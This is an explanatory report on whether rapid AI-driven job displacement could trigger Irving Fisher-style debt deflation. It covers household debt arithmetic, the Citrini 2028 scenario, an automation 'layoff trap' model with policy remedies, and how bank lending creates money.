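# Debt deflation and credit stability under rapid AI-driven labor displacement

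## How falling prices and falling wages make debts heavier

Debt deflation occurs when falling prices and incomes make fixed debts harder to pay, and the effort to pay them pushes prices and incomes down further. Economists developed the idea in the early 1930s to explain the Great Depression. It matters again because artificial intelligence (AI) may take over paid work faster than the workers it displaces can find other jobs. Their mortgages, car loans and card balances would not shrink with their pay. Could fast automation start a debt deflation through lost wages, heavy household debt and losses at lenders?

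In September 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), said that AI had not yet had a material impact on the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare anyway (Campbell, 2026, *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*). In November, he discussed AI's potential effects on the financial system (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). Earlier, in February, Fortune (2026) described a much more extreme scenario from the research firm Citrini, in which borrowers with excellent credit records permanently lose their earning power and the $13 trillion US mortgage market fractures.

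Nearly all household debt is nominal debt: the contract sets the payments in money, and they do not change when prices or wages change. A family with a $1,500 monthly mortgage payment owes $1,500 next year too, whatever has happened to its pay or to the price of groceries. (An adjustable interest rate can move the payment, but it follows market interest rates and not the family's pay.)

Deflation is a sustained fall in the average price of everything people buy. A fall in television prices is not deflation if rents and food prices rise enough to offset it. When prices keep rising but more slowly, economists call it disinflation.

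The real debt burden measures a debt against what money buys, while the debt-to-income ratio measures it against the borrower's income. In *Booms and Depressions*, the Yale economist Irving Fisher (1932) illustrated the real burden with a farmer who borrows when wheat sells at $1.00 a bushel and repays when it sells at 50 cents. The farmer repays the same number of dollars but needs twice as much wheat to do it. The two measures move together for a wheat farmer, whose income depends on the price of wheat, but they can diverge for someone who lives on a wage.

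A borrower who fails to pay as the contract requires is in default. Lenders often protect themselves with collateral, property such as a house or land that they may take and sell after a default. Falling prices weaken this protection too. Fisher's farmer gets fewer dollars for the crop, and the land securing the loan is also worth fewer dollars to the creditor.

### Fisher's nine links

*The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933) sets out Fisher's theory in 49 numbered statements, which he called a tentative creed. His central claim is that too much debt at the start, followed soon after by a falling price level, does more damage in great depressions than all other causes combined.

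The chain starts with over-indebtedness, which Fisher used loosely to mean debts that are too big relative to income, wealth and other things. Due dates matter as well as size, because a loan that the lender can call in tomorrow is more dangerous than the same sum due in ten years. At some point debtors or creditors become alarmed, and nine consequences follow.

1. Debtors try to pay down what they owe, and to raise the cash they sell what they have: stocks, bonds, farmland. Sometimes the lender sells the collateral for them. Fisher called this distress selling. The seller acts because a low price threatens ruin, where a normal seller acts because the price is attractive.
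2. As borrowers pay off bank loans, bank deposits shrink. The money that remains also changes hands more slowly.
3. The price level falls, or, as Fisher liked to put it, the dollar swells.
4. The net worth of businesses falls by a larger proportion than prices do, because their assets lose value while their debts stay put. Some go bankrupt.
5. Profits fall in the same way. Receipts drop with prices, while interest, rent and salaries drop late or not at all.
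6. Firms that are losing money cut output and trade, and lay off workers.
7. Pessimism spreads.
8. People hoard cash, and money circulates more slowly still.
9. Interest rates split. The rates that lenders quote fall, but real rates, which allow for the change in prices, rise. Someone who borrows $100 at 5% and repays $105, when those dollars buy what $106 bought a year earlier, has really paid 6%.

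This is a logical order, and Fisher did not expect events to follow it exactly. In his rough chronology, mild gloom comes first, and then liquidation, distress selling and more gloom recur at stage after stage. He thought a network of mutual influences described the process better than a single line. But he insisted that every link between the first and the last works through falling prices. If something stops prices from falling, most of the chain does not happen.

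A bank makes a loan by adding a deposit to the borrower's account, and that deposit disappears when the borrower repays, whereas repaying another person only transfers money. New loans ordinarily replace the lost deposits, but in a rush to repay they do not, so the public has less money to spend and prices fall. Demeulemeester (2023), in *Investigating the "Debt–Money–Prices" Triangle*, traces how Fisher's views on this shifted. In 1932 he treated the loss of deposits as the main reason prices fall, but he gave it less prominence in his 1933 paper. By 1935 it was central to his thinking, and he blamed the banking system for letting checking deposits shrink from $23 billion to $15 billion between 1929 and 1933. On this view, only repaying debts to commercial banks shrinks the money supply directly. Other debts add pressure, for instance when someone who owes money elsewhere pays off a bank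 loan to reduce their total debt.

### Why paying can make the debt grow

Each debtor who pays down a loan is acting sensibly. Fisher even argued that a debtor who holds out comes off worse, because others will repay and prices will fall anyway, and the holdout must then repay the whole debt, not just part of it, in more valuable dollars. Banks that call in loans are in the same position toward one another. But if everyone repays at once, prices may fall faster than debts do. In that case, "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe," as Fisher wrote in the paper's best-known line, because each dollar still owed is worth more.

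Fisher illustrated this with the years from 1929 to March 1933. By his estimate repayment and default had cut American debts by about 20%, while the dollar had gained about 75% in what it could buy. Multiply what remained of the debts by the new value of the dollar:

(100% − 20%) × (100% + 75%) = 140%

Real debt had risen by about 40% after the country had tried hard for more than three years to get out of debt.

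Real debt rises whenever prices fall by a larger proportion than debts do. If debts fall by a fraction *x* and prices fall by a fraction *y*, real debt is multiplied by (1 − *x*) / (1 − *y*), which is more than 1 whenever *y* is bigger than *x*. If a dollar buys 75% more, prices have fallen by about 43%, well over the 20% fall in debts. Had prices fallen by exactly 20%, the repayment would have left real debt unchanged.

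One should not lean too hard on the 40%. Fisher measured the dollar by wholesale commodity prices, which usually swing further than the prices families pay in shops, so the figure fits a business or a farm better than a household. It also covers debts of every kind, public debt included. The 1932 book has a breakdown for the three years to March 1932, when by the same yardstick a dollar bought what $1.53 had bought in 1929:

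| Debt | Change in dollars owed | Change in real debt |
|---|---|---|
| Farm mortgages | −20% | +22% |
| Other mortgages | −30% | +8% |
| Commercial bank loans | −22% | +20% |
| Brokers' loans | −94% | −91% |

Brokers' loans, which financed share purchases and which lenders could call at once, shrank so fast that no plausible fall in prices could have kept their real value from falling. Mortgages on homes and other non-farm property lost almost a third of their dollar value, but their real value rose slightly. Some of the inputs to the original table are "little better than shrewd guesses", according to its own note. Errors in them could easily account for the small increase for those mortgages, but are less likely to explain the bigger increases for other debts.

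Fisher thought that if the initial debts are modest, repayment reduces them faster than falling prices increase their real burden, and the spiral ends on its own. If the debts are very large, the real burden keeps growing until bankruptcies have wiped out enough of the debt, which he considered a needless and cruel way to recover. He proposed reflation instead, which meant deliberately raising the price level back to the average level at which people had contracted their debts, and then keeping it there. He held that this was always possible. He cited Sweden, which had kept its price level within 2% of a chosen target for almost two years, and the reversal of the fall in American prices after Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933. That was a short record for so strong a claim, and economists still argue about how far a central bank can raise prices at will.

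### Debt without deflation, and machines without debt

Fisher argued that over-indebtedness and falling prices do much more harm together than either does alone. When an inflationary force keeps over-indebtedness from lowering prices, the resulting slump is "far milder and far more regular". When prices fall for reasons other than debt, and not much debt is outstanding, the harm is also much smaller. He compared over-indebtedness leading to falling prices to a bad cold turning into pneumonia.

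Fisher wrote little about machines that replace workers. His 1933 paper mentions technological unemployment once, in a list of minor problems that would remain even if the dollar kept a perfectly stable value. He thought it would still need attention, but he did not regard it as a cause of great depressions. He was blunter in the book: "a depression is not caused by unemployment—quite the other way". In his account, debts push down prices, falling prices reduce profits, and only then do firms lay people off.

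Fisher's chain is hard to apply directly to AI because a spiral that begins with displaced workers enters it at the sixth link and has to work backward to the debts. He did leave some room for this. His book mentions that unemployment reduces purchasing power, and the links all affect one another. It also describes a worker who falls ill, loses wages and borrows to get by. But Fisher thought that such loans, which people take reluctantly and lenders limit according to the available security, seldom add up to general over-indebtedness except in a war. He was also describing new borrowing after a misfortune, and he gave little attention to households that already have a large mortgage when their wages stop, which is what worries people now.

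New technology matters much more in the theory as a reason to borrow. Fisher thought over-indebtedness most often starts with a new opportunity to invest at an unusually high profit, often because of an invention. An investor who expects to make 100% a year and can borrow at 6% will be tempted to borrow heavily. Canals, railways and the new industries of the 1920s all attracted debt this way, and he believed the enthusiasm usually had a real basis before it became excessive. AI could lead to a debt problem in the same way, without displacing anyone, if companies borrow heavily to build it and the returns disappoint.

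Falling prices squeeze profits because costs lag behind, but Fisher noted in a footnote to his 1932 book that a business may escape the squeeze if inventions or better management cut its costs far enough. So even in his own theory, the effect of falling prices depends a good deal on why they are falling.

### One household, three cases

Fisher's typical debtors were businesses and farmers, whose income comes from selling things at the prices that fall. Most households sell labor, so a fall in prices and a fall in wages are separate events for them and affect their debts very differently.

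Suppose a household takes home $80,000 a year in pay after tax. It owes $240,000 on its mortgage and pays $20,000 a year toward it, which leaves $60,000 to live on. Then prices, pay, or both fall by 20%. For simplicity, the debt and the yearly payment stay the same.

| | Yearly pay | Debt-to-income ratio | Payments as share of pay | Debt, in goods at starting prices | Left to live on, in goods at starting prices |
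|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $80,000 | 3.0 | 25% | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Prices fall, pay holds | $80,000 | 3.0 | 25% | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| Pay falls, prices hold | $64,000 | 3.75 | 31% | $240,000 | $44,000 |
| Both fall | $64,000 | 3.75 | 31% | $300,000 | $55,000 |

When only prices fall, the real debt burden rises by a quarter, as Fisher would predict. Yet the household has no more trouble paying than before, because its debt-to-income ratio has not changed, and the $60,000 left after the mortgage now buys what $75,000 used to. Fisher wrote that salaried workers and bondholders with safe money incomes gain when prices fall, though he added that in a depression most of them get frightened and start to wonder how safe those incomes are.

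An employer whose prices have fallen by 20% cannot keep paying the same wages for long unless its costs per unit have fallen too. If better technology has made production cheaper, lower prices and steady pay can last. If prices fell because customers stopped buying, profits shrink and layoffs follow. Falling prices can also wipe out a homeowner's equity, even while steady pay and lower prices ease the monthly budget. If a house worth $300,000 carries a $240,000 mortgage and house prices fall by 20%, the owner's $60,000 stake is gone. A family that can afford its payments will usually keep making them, but it could no longer raise money by selling the house if something else went wrong.

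When only pay falls, there is no deflation, so Fisher's measure of the real debt burden does not change. But the household is in serious trouble because its debt-to-income ratio has risen from 3.0 to 3.75, payments take almost a third of its income, and it has $44,000 to cover living costs that are still $60,000.

When prices and wages fall together, the ratio rises as much as when wages fall alone, but the household is better off than in that case because the goods it buys are cheaper. It is still worse off than at the start, entirely because the mortgage takes a larger share of its wage, which otherwise buys as much as before.

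Lower prices can make up for lost pay, but for anyone in debt, prices have to fall further than pay does. With pay down 20%, this household has $44,000 left for a basket of goods that used to cost $60,000, so prices would need to fall by about 27% for it to live as it did before. The gap between the fall in pay and the fall in prices it requires is wider for households that owe more. Losses of pay are also uneven. If AI displaces one worker in five and the other four keep their full pay, average pay still falls by 20%, but four households can pay their lenders as before while the fifth has no wage to pay them from.

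Mason and Jayadev (2014), in *"Fisher Dynamics" in US Household Debt, 1929–2011*, turned the same logic into a method for explaining the history of American household debt. Their starting point is that the debt-to-income ratio can change a great deal even when nobody changes how much they borrow. An earlier version, Mason and Jayadev (2012), in *Fisher Dynamics in Household Debt*, gives the rule for one year's change in the ratio *b*:

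change in *b* ≈ *d* + (*i* − *g* − π) × *b*

Here *d* is new borrowing minus interest payments, as a share of income, *i* is the average interest rate on the debt, *g* is the growth of real income, and π is inflation. Only the sum of *g* and π matters, and it equals the growth of money income. Deflation therefore raises the ratio only to the extent that it lowers money incomes. If real incomes grow fast enough to keep money incomes level, falling prices do not raise the ratio.

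If borrowers owe three times their annual income at 5% interest and their money incomes grow by 4% a year, their debt-to-income ratio holds steady when their payments to lenders exceed their new borrowing by 3% of income. If their incomes instead shrink by 2% a year, the payments must exceed new borrowing by 21% of income. Borrowers have to cut their spending to make these payments, which lowers the incomes of the people they buy from.

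Between 1929 and 1933, American households' debt fell in dollars but rose sharply relative to the size of the economy. Mason and Jayadev attribute the whole increase to the collapse of national income in money terms, and find that deflation and lost output contributed about equally to that collapse. Falling prices therefore account for only about half of the increase by this measure, even in the case that gave Fisher his theory. The years from 1980 to 2000 are closer to the example of a household whose pay disappoints while prices hold up. Prices rose throughout the period, and households borrowed less, net of interest, than in the previous two decades. Their debt-to-income ratio still rose, because interest rates were higher and inflation was lower. This is an accounting result and does not establish how households would have behaved under other conditions.

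## The case that automation could start a debt spiral

The best-known argument that AI could start a debt spiral begins with lost pay, and falling prices play only a small part in it. In February 2026, Citrini Research and Alap Shah, an investment manager, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which they called "a scenario, not a prediction". It is a fictional memo to investors, dated June 2028, explaining how a crash happened and using real companies as examples. In the memo, AI works as well as its backers hope, and this hurts nearly everyone who lives on a professional salary.

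By the memo's date, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

### From layoffs to lower spending

The scenario's clearest example is ServiceNow, which charges for its software per user. When its customers replace 15% of their staff with AI, they cancel 15% of their licenses. ServiceNow's growth slows, so it lays off 15% of its own workers and spends the savings on AI. Other companies with large office payrolls do the same. Each company is acting sensibly, but the workers they lay off buy less. This weakens other companies and gives them a reason to cut jobs too, in a loop that Citrini Research says has "no natural brake".

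According to the memo, falling sales would not slow automation the way they usually slow investment, because companies pay for AI out of the wage bill. For example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Because the switch saves money, a company in trouble would want to make it sooner.

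Of the $30 million that workers have lost, half goes to AI suppliers, and the other half either stays with the company as profit or reaches customers as lower prices. Total spending falls, as the argument requires, only if the people who end up with the $30 million spend less of it than the workers did. The share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends, called the marginal propensity to consume, is generally lower for wealthy owners than for workers. The memo calls the result "ghost GDP", output that counts in the national accounts but does not come back to households as pay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, objected that this treats the lost wages as gone for good, when past productivity gains mostly moved value to other parts of the economy. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Citrini’s Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought*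 that prices should fall along with wages, so real incomes might hold up.

Most of the displaced professionals in the scenario find work, but for much less money. A product manager who earned $180,000 at the software company Salesforce searches for six months and ends up making $45,000 driving for Uber. If her mortgage payments had taken a quarter of her old salary, they would now take all of her income. So many other people turn to driving that pay falls for existing drivers, and then self-driving vehicles start to take over the work.

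Professionals account for a disproportionate share of consumer spending. Citrini Research puts the top 10% of earners at more than half of all US consumer spending. It supposes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4%, but doesn't show how it arrived at that figure. Well-paid families can also live on savings for two or three quarters, so the damage appears late in official data. In the memo's fictional scenario, people who still have jobs save more because they fear losing them, and the economy is in recession by the spring of 2027.

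### From lower spending to bad loans

Up to this point there is a recession but no debt crisis. The first large losses come in private credit, loans to companies from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. By the memo's figures, private credit grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion in 2026. Much of it financed takeovers of software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In the scenario, customers stop renewing because AI lets them build the software themselves or do without it. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and the lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar.

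Private credit funds can normally wait out losses like these, because their investors have agreed not to withdraw money for seven to ten years. But several of the largest fund managers have bought life insurers and lend out the policyholders' savings. Regulators in the scenario require insurers to hold more capital against such loans, so the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a market that is already falling. These sales are close to Fisher's distress selling, except that a regulator forces them rather than a creditor.

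Mortgages come next in the memo. Lenders assume that a borrower will earn roughly the same income for up to 30 years. The memo's borrowers had excellent credit scores and paid 20% of the price up front. Unlike many of the mortgages behind the 2008 crisis, "the loans were good on day one". When their pay falls, these families keep up the mortgage by running up card debt, drawing on retirement savings and cutting almost everything nonessential, so the debt reduces spending long before anyone defaults. When some finally have to sell, the likely buyers have lost income too, and house prices fall by 11% in a year in San Francisco and 9% in Seattle.

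In the memo, late mortgage payments are rising in a few cities but remain well below 2008 levels, although news accounts tend to describe a mortgage market that has already broken. Citrini worries that the market could crack in the second half of 2028, and if it does, Citrini expects share prices to end up about 57% below their peak.

The government struggles to respond because most of its revenue comes from taxing work. Federal receipts run 12% below the official forecast just as more families need help, and Congress argues over how to pay for that help. Cutting interest rates would help lenders and some borrowers, but Citrini Research thinks it would not bring back the jobs, because an AI agent would still do the product manager's work for $200 a month.

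Little of this is debt deflation as Fisher described it. The memo mentions a "deflationary spiral" but gives no path for consumer prices, and its debtors most resemble a household whose pay falls while prices hold. The drop in the labor share does not necessarily leave workers as a group with fewer dollars to pay their debts. If nominal national income grew by 5% a year from 2024 to 2028, it would rise by about 22%, and a 46% share in 2028 would be about the same number of dollars as a 56% share in 2024. The memo reports growth of at least roughly that rate during the boom, followed by a recession of unstated depth. Its case therefore depends heavily on the losses falling on people who owe large mortgages.

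Investors took the scenario seriously, at least briefly. The memo came out on a Sunday. On Monday, American Express fell 7.2% and the delivery company DoorDash fell 6.6%, while the S&P 500 fell about 1%, according to a commenter in a forum thread that shares the memo's title, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly attributed that week's dip to the memo. By Thursday, the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. A fall in the shares of companies that the memo names as losers is weak evidence that the rest of the scenario would follow.

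### Why firms might not stop

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that companies would go through with layoffs even if they could see that the layoffs would lose them customers, because each company keeps all of the savings from its own layoffs but bears only a small part of the lost sales. The paper points to the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

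Their model has *N* identical firms selling to the same customers. Each firm starts with people doing all its jobs and decides what share of them, α, to hand over to AI. Four quantities matter:

- *s* is the saving on each job, the wage minus the cost of the AI that replaces it.
- *k* measures friction. The first jobs are easy to automate and each further one is harder, so the job at point α costs an extra *k* × α to hand over.
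- *ℓ* is the spending that the whole group of firms loses when one worker loses a job. It equals the wage, times the part of that wage that the worker does not get back from a new job or from benefits, times the part of income that workers spend on these firms' products.
- *N* matters because the firms share their customers equally, so each one gets 1/*N* of all sales.

Per job, a firm's profit is then

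starting profit + *s* × α − *k* × α² / 2 − *ℓ* × (average α across all firms)

The last term produces the trap. When a firm automates one more job, customers spend *ℓ* less in total, but they spread that cut over all *N* firms. The firm that made the decision loses only *ℓ*/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest. It keeps automating until the friction on the next job has used up the saving that is left:

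α for a firm acting alone = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss:

α that maximizes joint profit = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

The first figure exceeds the second by *ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*) / *k*. The gap is zero for a monopolist, who has no rivals to push the loss onto, and it grows as the number of firms rises. (Both formulas apply as long as the answer lies between 0 and 1. Outside that range, firms automate nothing or everything.)

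Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the gap with a wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.3, so the saving is 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products and get back 30% of any pay they lose, so each lost job removes 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35 of sales. With friction of 1 and a very large number of firms, each firm's own share of the lost sales is close to zero. It automates 70% of its jobs, although 35% would maximize joint profit. The same formulas show what happens with fewer firms, and what everyone ends up with:

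| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Profit per job, compared with no automation | Workers' income, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +0.061 | 76% |
| 2 | 52.5% | +0.046 | 63% |
| 10 | 66.5% | +0.012 | 53% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51% |

When there are very many firms, workers lose almost half their income and the owners gain nothing, because lost sales and friction cancel the entire saving. The owners' gain is exactly zero only because of the numbers used here. If workers spent more of their income on the firms' products, or got back less of their lost pay, automation would leave the owners worse off than before.

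Warning the firms would not help, because each one gains by automating whatever its rivals do. Even if they automate and its sales fall, it still does better by automating too and collecting the savings. The trap is worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose AI costs 0.8 instead of 0.3, there is no friction, and ten firms compete. A firm that replaces a worker saves 0.2 and loses 0.035 of its own sales, so it replaces everyone. Once all ten have done so, each has lost 0.35 of sales per job to save 0.2. All of them would be better off if none had started, but any of them would still break an agreement to stop.

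In an extension of the model where an AI produces more per job than a person, firms automate even further past the point that maximizes their joint profit, because each also hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating faster. When they all do this, none gains market share.

### Which remedies change the choice

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether each of six remedies closes the gap between what firms do and what would maximize their joint profit.

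| Remedy | Effect on the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on each automated job | Closes it | Makes the firm pay for the sales its rivals lose |
| Retraining | Narrows it | Displaced workers recover more of their pay and keep spending |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Narrows it | Some of the profit comes back as spending |
| Agreements between firms | Narrow it at best | Members gain by cheating, and outsiders carry on as before |
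| Universal basic income | None | Adds the same amount to sales however much a firm automates |
| Tax on profits | None | The choice that earns the most before tax still earns the most after it |

The tax works by reducing what a firm gains from automating one more job. The right rate equals the loss that falls on rivals, *ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*). In the example with very many firms, that is 0.35 per job, which cuts the saving from 0.7 to 0.35 and automation from 70% to 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and if the retraining worked, the rate could come down over time. But the government would need to know how many jobs each firm had automated, which is hard to observe, and work might move abroad if only one country imposed the tax.

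Shah instead wants governments to consider taxing windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026). In this model, a proportional tax on profits would not prevent any layoffs, but the money could help the people laid off.

Profit-sharing would reduce automation less than readers might infer from the table. With ten firms and the numbers used above, giving workers all the profit would lower automation only from 66.5% to 63.6%. Workers spend half of what they receive on the ten firms' products, and nine-tenths of that spending goes to any given firm's rivals, so each firm still has little reason to automate less.

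The paper's abstract makes a slightly stronger claim than the model supports when it says that only an automation tax can solve the problem. If displaced workers recovered all their lost pay, *ℓ* would be zero and the gap would disappear without a tax. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prove both results but consider full recovery unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have had large, lasting pay losses. The paper's conclusion about basic income applies only to a payment that everyone receives. Benefits paid only to displaced workers would count as recovered income and narrow the gap.

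### What the model leaves out

The model contains no debt, money or central bank. It has a single sector and a single period, and in the basic version wages do not change and owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. The extensions relax some of these assumptions. When wages fall as people lose their jobs, automation saves firms less money, so they automate less. But they still ignore the harm to their rivals, and lower wages make fixed mortgage payments harder to meet. When new firms can enter freely, the gap usually remains, and extra competition can widen it.

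The most important omission from the basic version is owners' spending, because the argument requires owners to spend less of the money they gain than workers would have. If owners spend enough of their gains on the firms' products, total sales no longer fall. In the example, they would have to spend half, the same proportion as workers but of a smaller total. This is enough because displaced workers get back some of their pay, which leaves less lost spending to replace. If automating a job saves less than the spending it destroys, owners could not make up the difference even by spending the entire saving.

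The paper gives prices less attention than they deserve. In the basic version of its model, firms produce the same amount however many workers they replace, and when customers have less to spend, the price falls until everything sells. The model therefore has no idle factories and no shortage of goods. The losses it counts are losses of money income, and each remaining dollar buys more. In the extension with more productive AI, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what consumers gain from lower prices. But lower prices make up for less of the lost pay when a household has fixed debt payments, so debt would probably make the problem worse than it is in the model.

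The model also explains only half of the spiral described in the Citrini memo. It shows why firms might automate more than is good for them, but they then stop, at 70% of jobs in the example. A fall in sales does not make them automate further, because the level of sales does not appear in the formula for α. In the extension with more productive AI, weaker sales even reduce the incentive to automate, since there is less business to take from rivals. A spiral requires firms to automate more because their customers are spending less. That might well happen if falling sales force managers to look for savings they had put off, but the paper does not establish it.

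If Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right, profits should shrink during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small competitors, whereas cheaper production would normally raise profits. They say displacement has not yet reached the scale needed to see this effect, and they describe their result as a vulnerability, not a diagnosis of a current crisis.

### Adding the feedback

In March 2026, Xupeng Chen, an engineer at New York University, built a stress test in which displacement lowers spending, lower spending squeezes profit margins, and squeezed firms automate more. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast new tasks that employ people are created. If new tasks appear quickly enough, they absorb the displaced workers. If they lag behind, labor's share of income declines but settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster still, each round of displacement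 causes a larger one, and labor's share heads toward zero. Chen ran the model with 2,000 combinations of assumptions. New tasks absorbed the displacement in the median run, but about 14% of the runs produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. Because the 14% is a share of the combinations tested, it is not an estimate of the probability of a crisis. Some of the assumptions are also deliberately severe. For example, the model assumes that owners of capital spend only 15 cents of an extra dollar, while Chen's own sources put the figure at 30 to 40 cents.

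The proof that separates the three regimes appears to contain an error. It relies on an eigenvalue, a number that is negative when a disturbance fades and positive when it grows. The printed eigenvalue has a minus sign in front of the forces that drive displacement, so stronger displacement would make the economy more stable, which is the reverse of the condition Chen states. The minus sign may be a slip, since removing it would make the eigenvalue match that condition. The numbers also do not quite fit, because with the paper's values the explosive regime begins when AI capability grows by about 44% a year, yet the run Chen presents as explosive uses 40%. The three regimes are a plausible description of what could happen, but the paper does not reliably show where one gives way to the next. In November, Meng and Chen (2026) replaced the paper with *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null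 Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, which is instead about what employment data can exclude.

The March version includes debt, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out. Chen estimated that a borrower whose income is 1.5 times the payments due has about a 2% chance of defaulting each year. That chance rises to 18% if income falls permanently by 20%, and to 40% if it falls by 30%. This borrower is already badly stretched, with two-thirds of their income going to payments every year, though Chen calls them a typical borrower with good credit. For a household whose payments take a quarter of its pay, the same formula gives almost no risk of default after a 20% pay cut and a 50% risk after a 75% cut, the size of the one the product manager took. Small pay cuts spread across many such households would therefore do lenders little harm, but if the same total loss fell on only a few, many of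 those could default.

Chen adds that even a sharp rise in individual defaults would not amount to a mortgage crisis unless three other conditions held. The income losses would have to be permanent, they would have to hit many borrowers at once, and those borrowers would have to be unable to refinance or renegotiate their loans. Their ability to do so depends on interest rates, house prices and lenders' willingness, and very little on AI.

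## The endogenous-money account: banks create money when they lend

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas trace lost wages through company sales without including banks. Another group of economists starts with banks. They hold that money is endogenous, meaning banks create it when they lend, so the amount of money follows the demand for credit. In their view, a drop in borrowing cuts spending even if nobody has lost pay, and heavy private debt can push an economy into a slump that it does not escape by itself. Leading figures include the late American economist Hyman Minsky; the Australian economist Steve Keen, who warned of the 2008 crisis; and researchers at the Levy Economics Institute in New York State, where Minsky worked in the 1990s.

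### How a loan makes a deposit

McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), in *Money Creation in the Modern Economy*, explained that banks create deposits when they lend. The deposit that a bank adds to the borrower's account is new money, and nobody else's account goes down. Many people picture the reverse order, in which banks take in savings and then lend them out. A deposit is the bank's promise to pay, and the Bank of England's *Money in the modern economy* describes money as a special kind of debt that people accept in payment. Deposits made up 97% of the money that British households and companies held at the end of 2013.

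Suppose a country has only one bank, and the bank lends someone $10,000 to buy a car. This is how its books differ from the day before the loan:

| Event | Loans the bank holds | Deposits the bank owes | Who has the extra deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank makes the loan | +$10,000 | +$10,000 | The borrower |
| The borrower buys the car | +$10,000 | +$10,000 | The car dealer |
| The borrower repays $4,000 out of wages | +$6,000 | +$6,000 | The public as a whole |

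When the borrower buys the car, the money moves to the dealer's account. Repaying the loan destroys money, because the bank takes $4,000 off both the borrower's account and the loan, and no other account rises. The Bank of England gives the example of a credit card. A month of shopping creates deposits for the supermarket, and paying off the card in full destroys the same amount.

In a country with many banks, the dealer probably uses a different one. The lender then has to send the dealer's bank some of its reserves, the money that banks keep at the central bank. A bank that financed all its loans this way would soon run out, so it has to attract deposits or borrow, and that cost limits how much it can profitably lend. Bad loans and regulation also limit lending. The total stock of reserves does not, because the central bank normally supplies as many as banks want at its chosen interest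 rate. The limits are weaker when all banks expand lending together, since each one picks up some of the deposits the others create.

### Why less borrowing means less spending

In *FINAL WORD*, Keen complained that most economists ignore private debt because they assume that lending only transfers spending power from savers to borrowers. A borrower who gets $10,000 from a saver can spend more, but the saver has to spend less, whereas if a bank creates the $10,000, nobody has to spend less. Conversely, when people pay off bank loans faster than banks make new ones, borrowers spend less and no saver gets the money to spend instead.

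Suppose a country's firms pay households $100 billion a year in wages, have no other costs, and keep any profit in the bank. Households start out owing banks $200 billion and spend everything they earn and borrow. Net borrowing is new loans minus repayments, and the example leaves out interest.

| Year | Households' pay | Net borrowing | Spending | Firms' profit | Debt at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
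| 1 | $100bn | $10bn | $110bn | $10bn | $210bn |
| 2 | $100bn | 0 | $100bn | 0 | $210bn |
| 3 | $100bn | −$5bn | $95bn | −$5bn | $205bn |

In the second year households stop adding to their debts, so spending falls by 9% and profits disappear, even though nobody's pay has fallen. In the third year households repay more than they borrow, and firms lose money. Firms will not accept losses for long, and once they cut pay or jobs, households have less money for spending and debt payments. To keep spending at $110 billion, households would have had to borrow another $10 billion every year while their pay stayed flat.

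The real effect is probably smaller than in the example, where every borrowed dollar buys something new. A mortgage often buys an existing house, and the seller may not spend the money. The Bank of England describes a first-time buyer who borrows to buy a house from an elderly person, who then uses the money to pay off an existing mortgage. The repayment destroys the new deposit, possibly without anyone having bought more goods. A fall in this kind of lending would therefore harm shops less than the table implies.

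The Bank of England also treats monetary policy as the ultimate limit on money creation. A central bank can lower interest rates to encourage borrowing, and when rates can't usefully go lower, it can buy bonds from investors, which adds to deposits directly. So one can accept that loans create deposits and still think a central bank could make up for a fall in lending. Keen's claim that falling private debt causes serious downturns needs the further assumption that central banks usually can't or don't offset the fall.

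AI could reduce net borrowing before it causes any defaults. Lenders are unlikely to offer large mortgages to people who have just lost their jobs, and people worried about their jobs may put off buying a house or a car.

### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

Minsky sorted borrowers by how well their income covers their payments. A hedge borrower can pay both the interest and the principal, the sum originally borrowed, out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but needs a new loan to replace the principal when it comes due. A Ponzi borrower cannot even pay all the interest, and has to borrow more or sell something. (The name comes from the swindler Charles Ponzi, but Minsky's Ponzi borrowers need not be dishonest.)

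In Minsky's theory, good times make borrowers more fragile. Dias de Carvalho and Ferreira Gabriel explain in *Financial fragility* that balance sheets are robust at the beginning of a cycle because people value assets and take on debts conservatively. After some years without trouble, expectations change and people borrow more against the same income.

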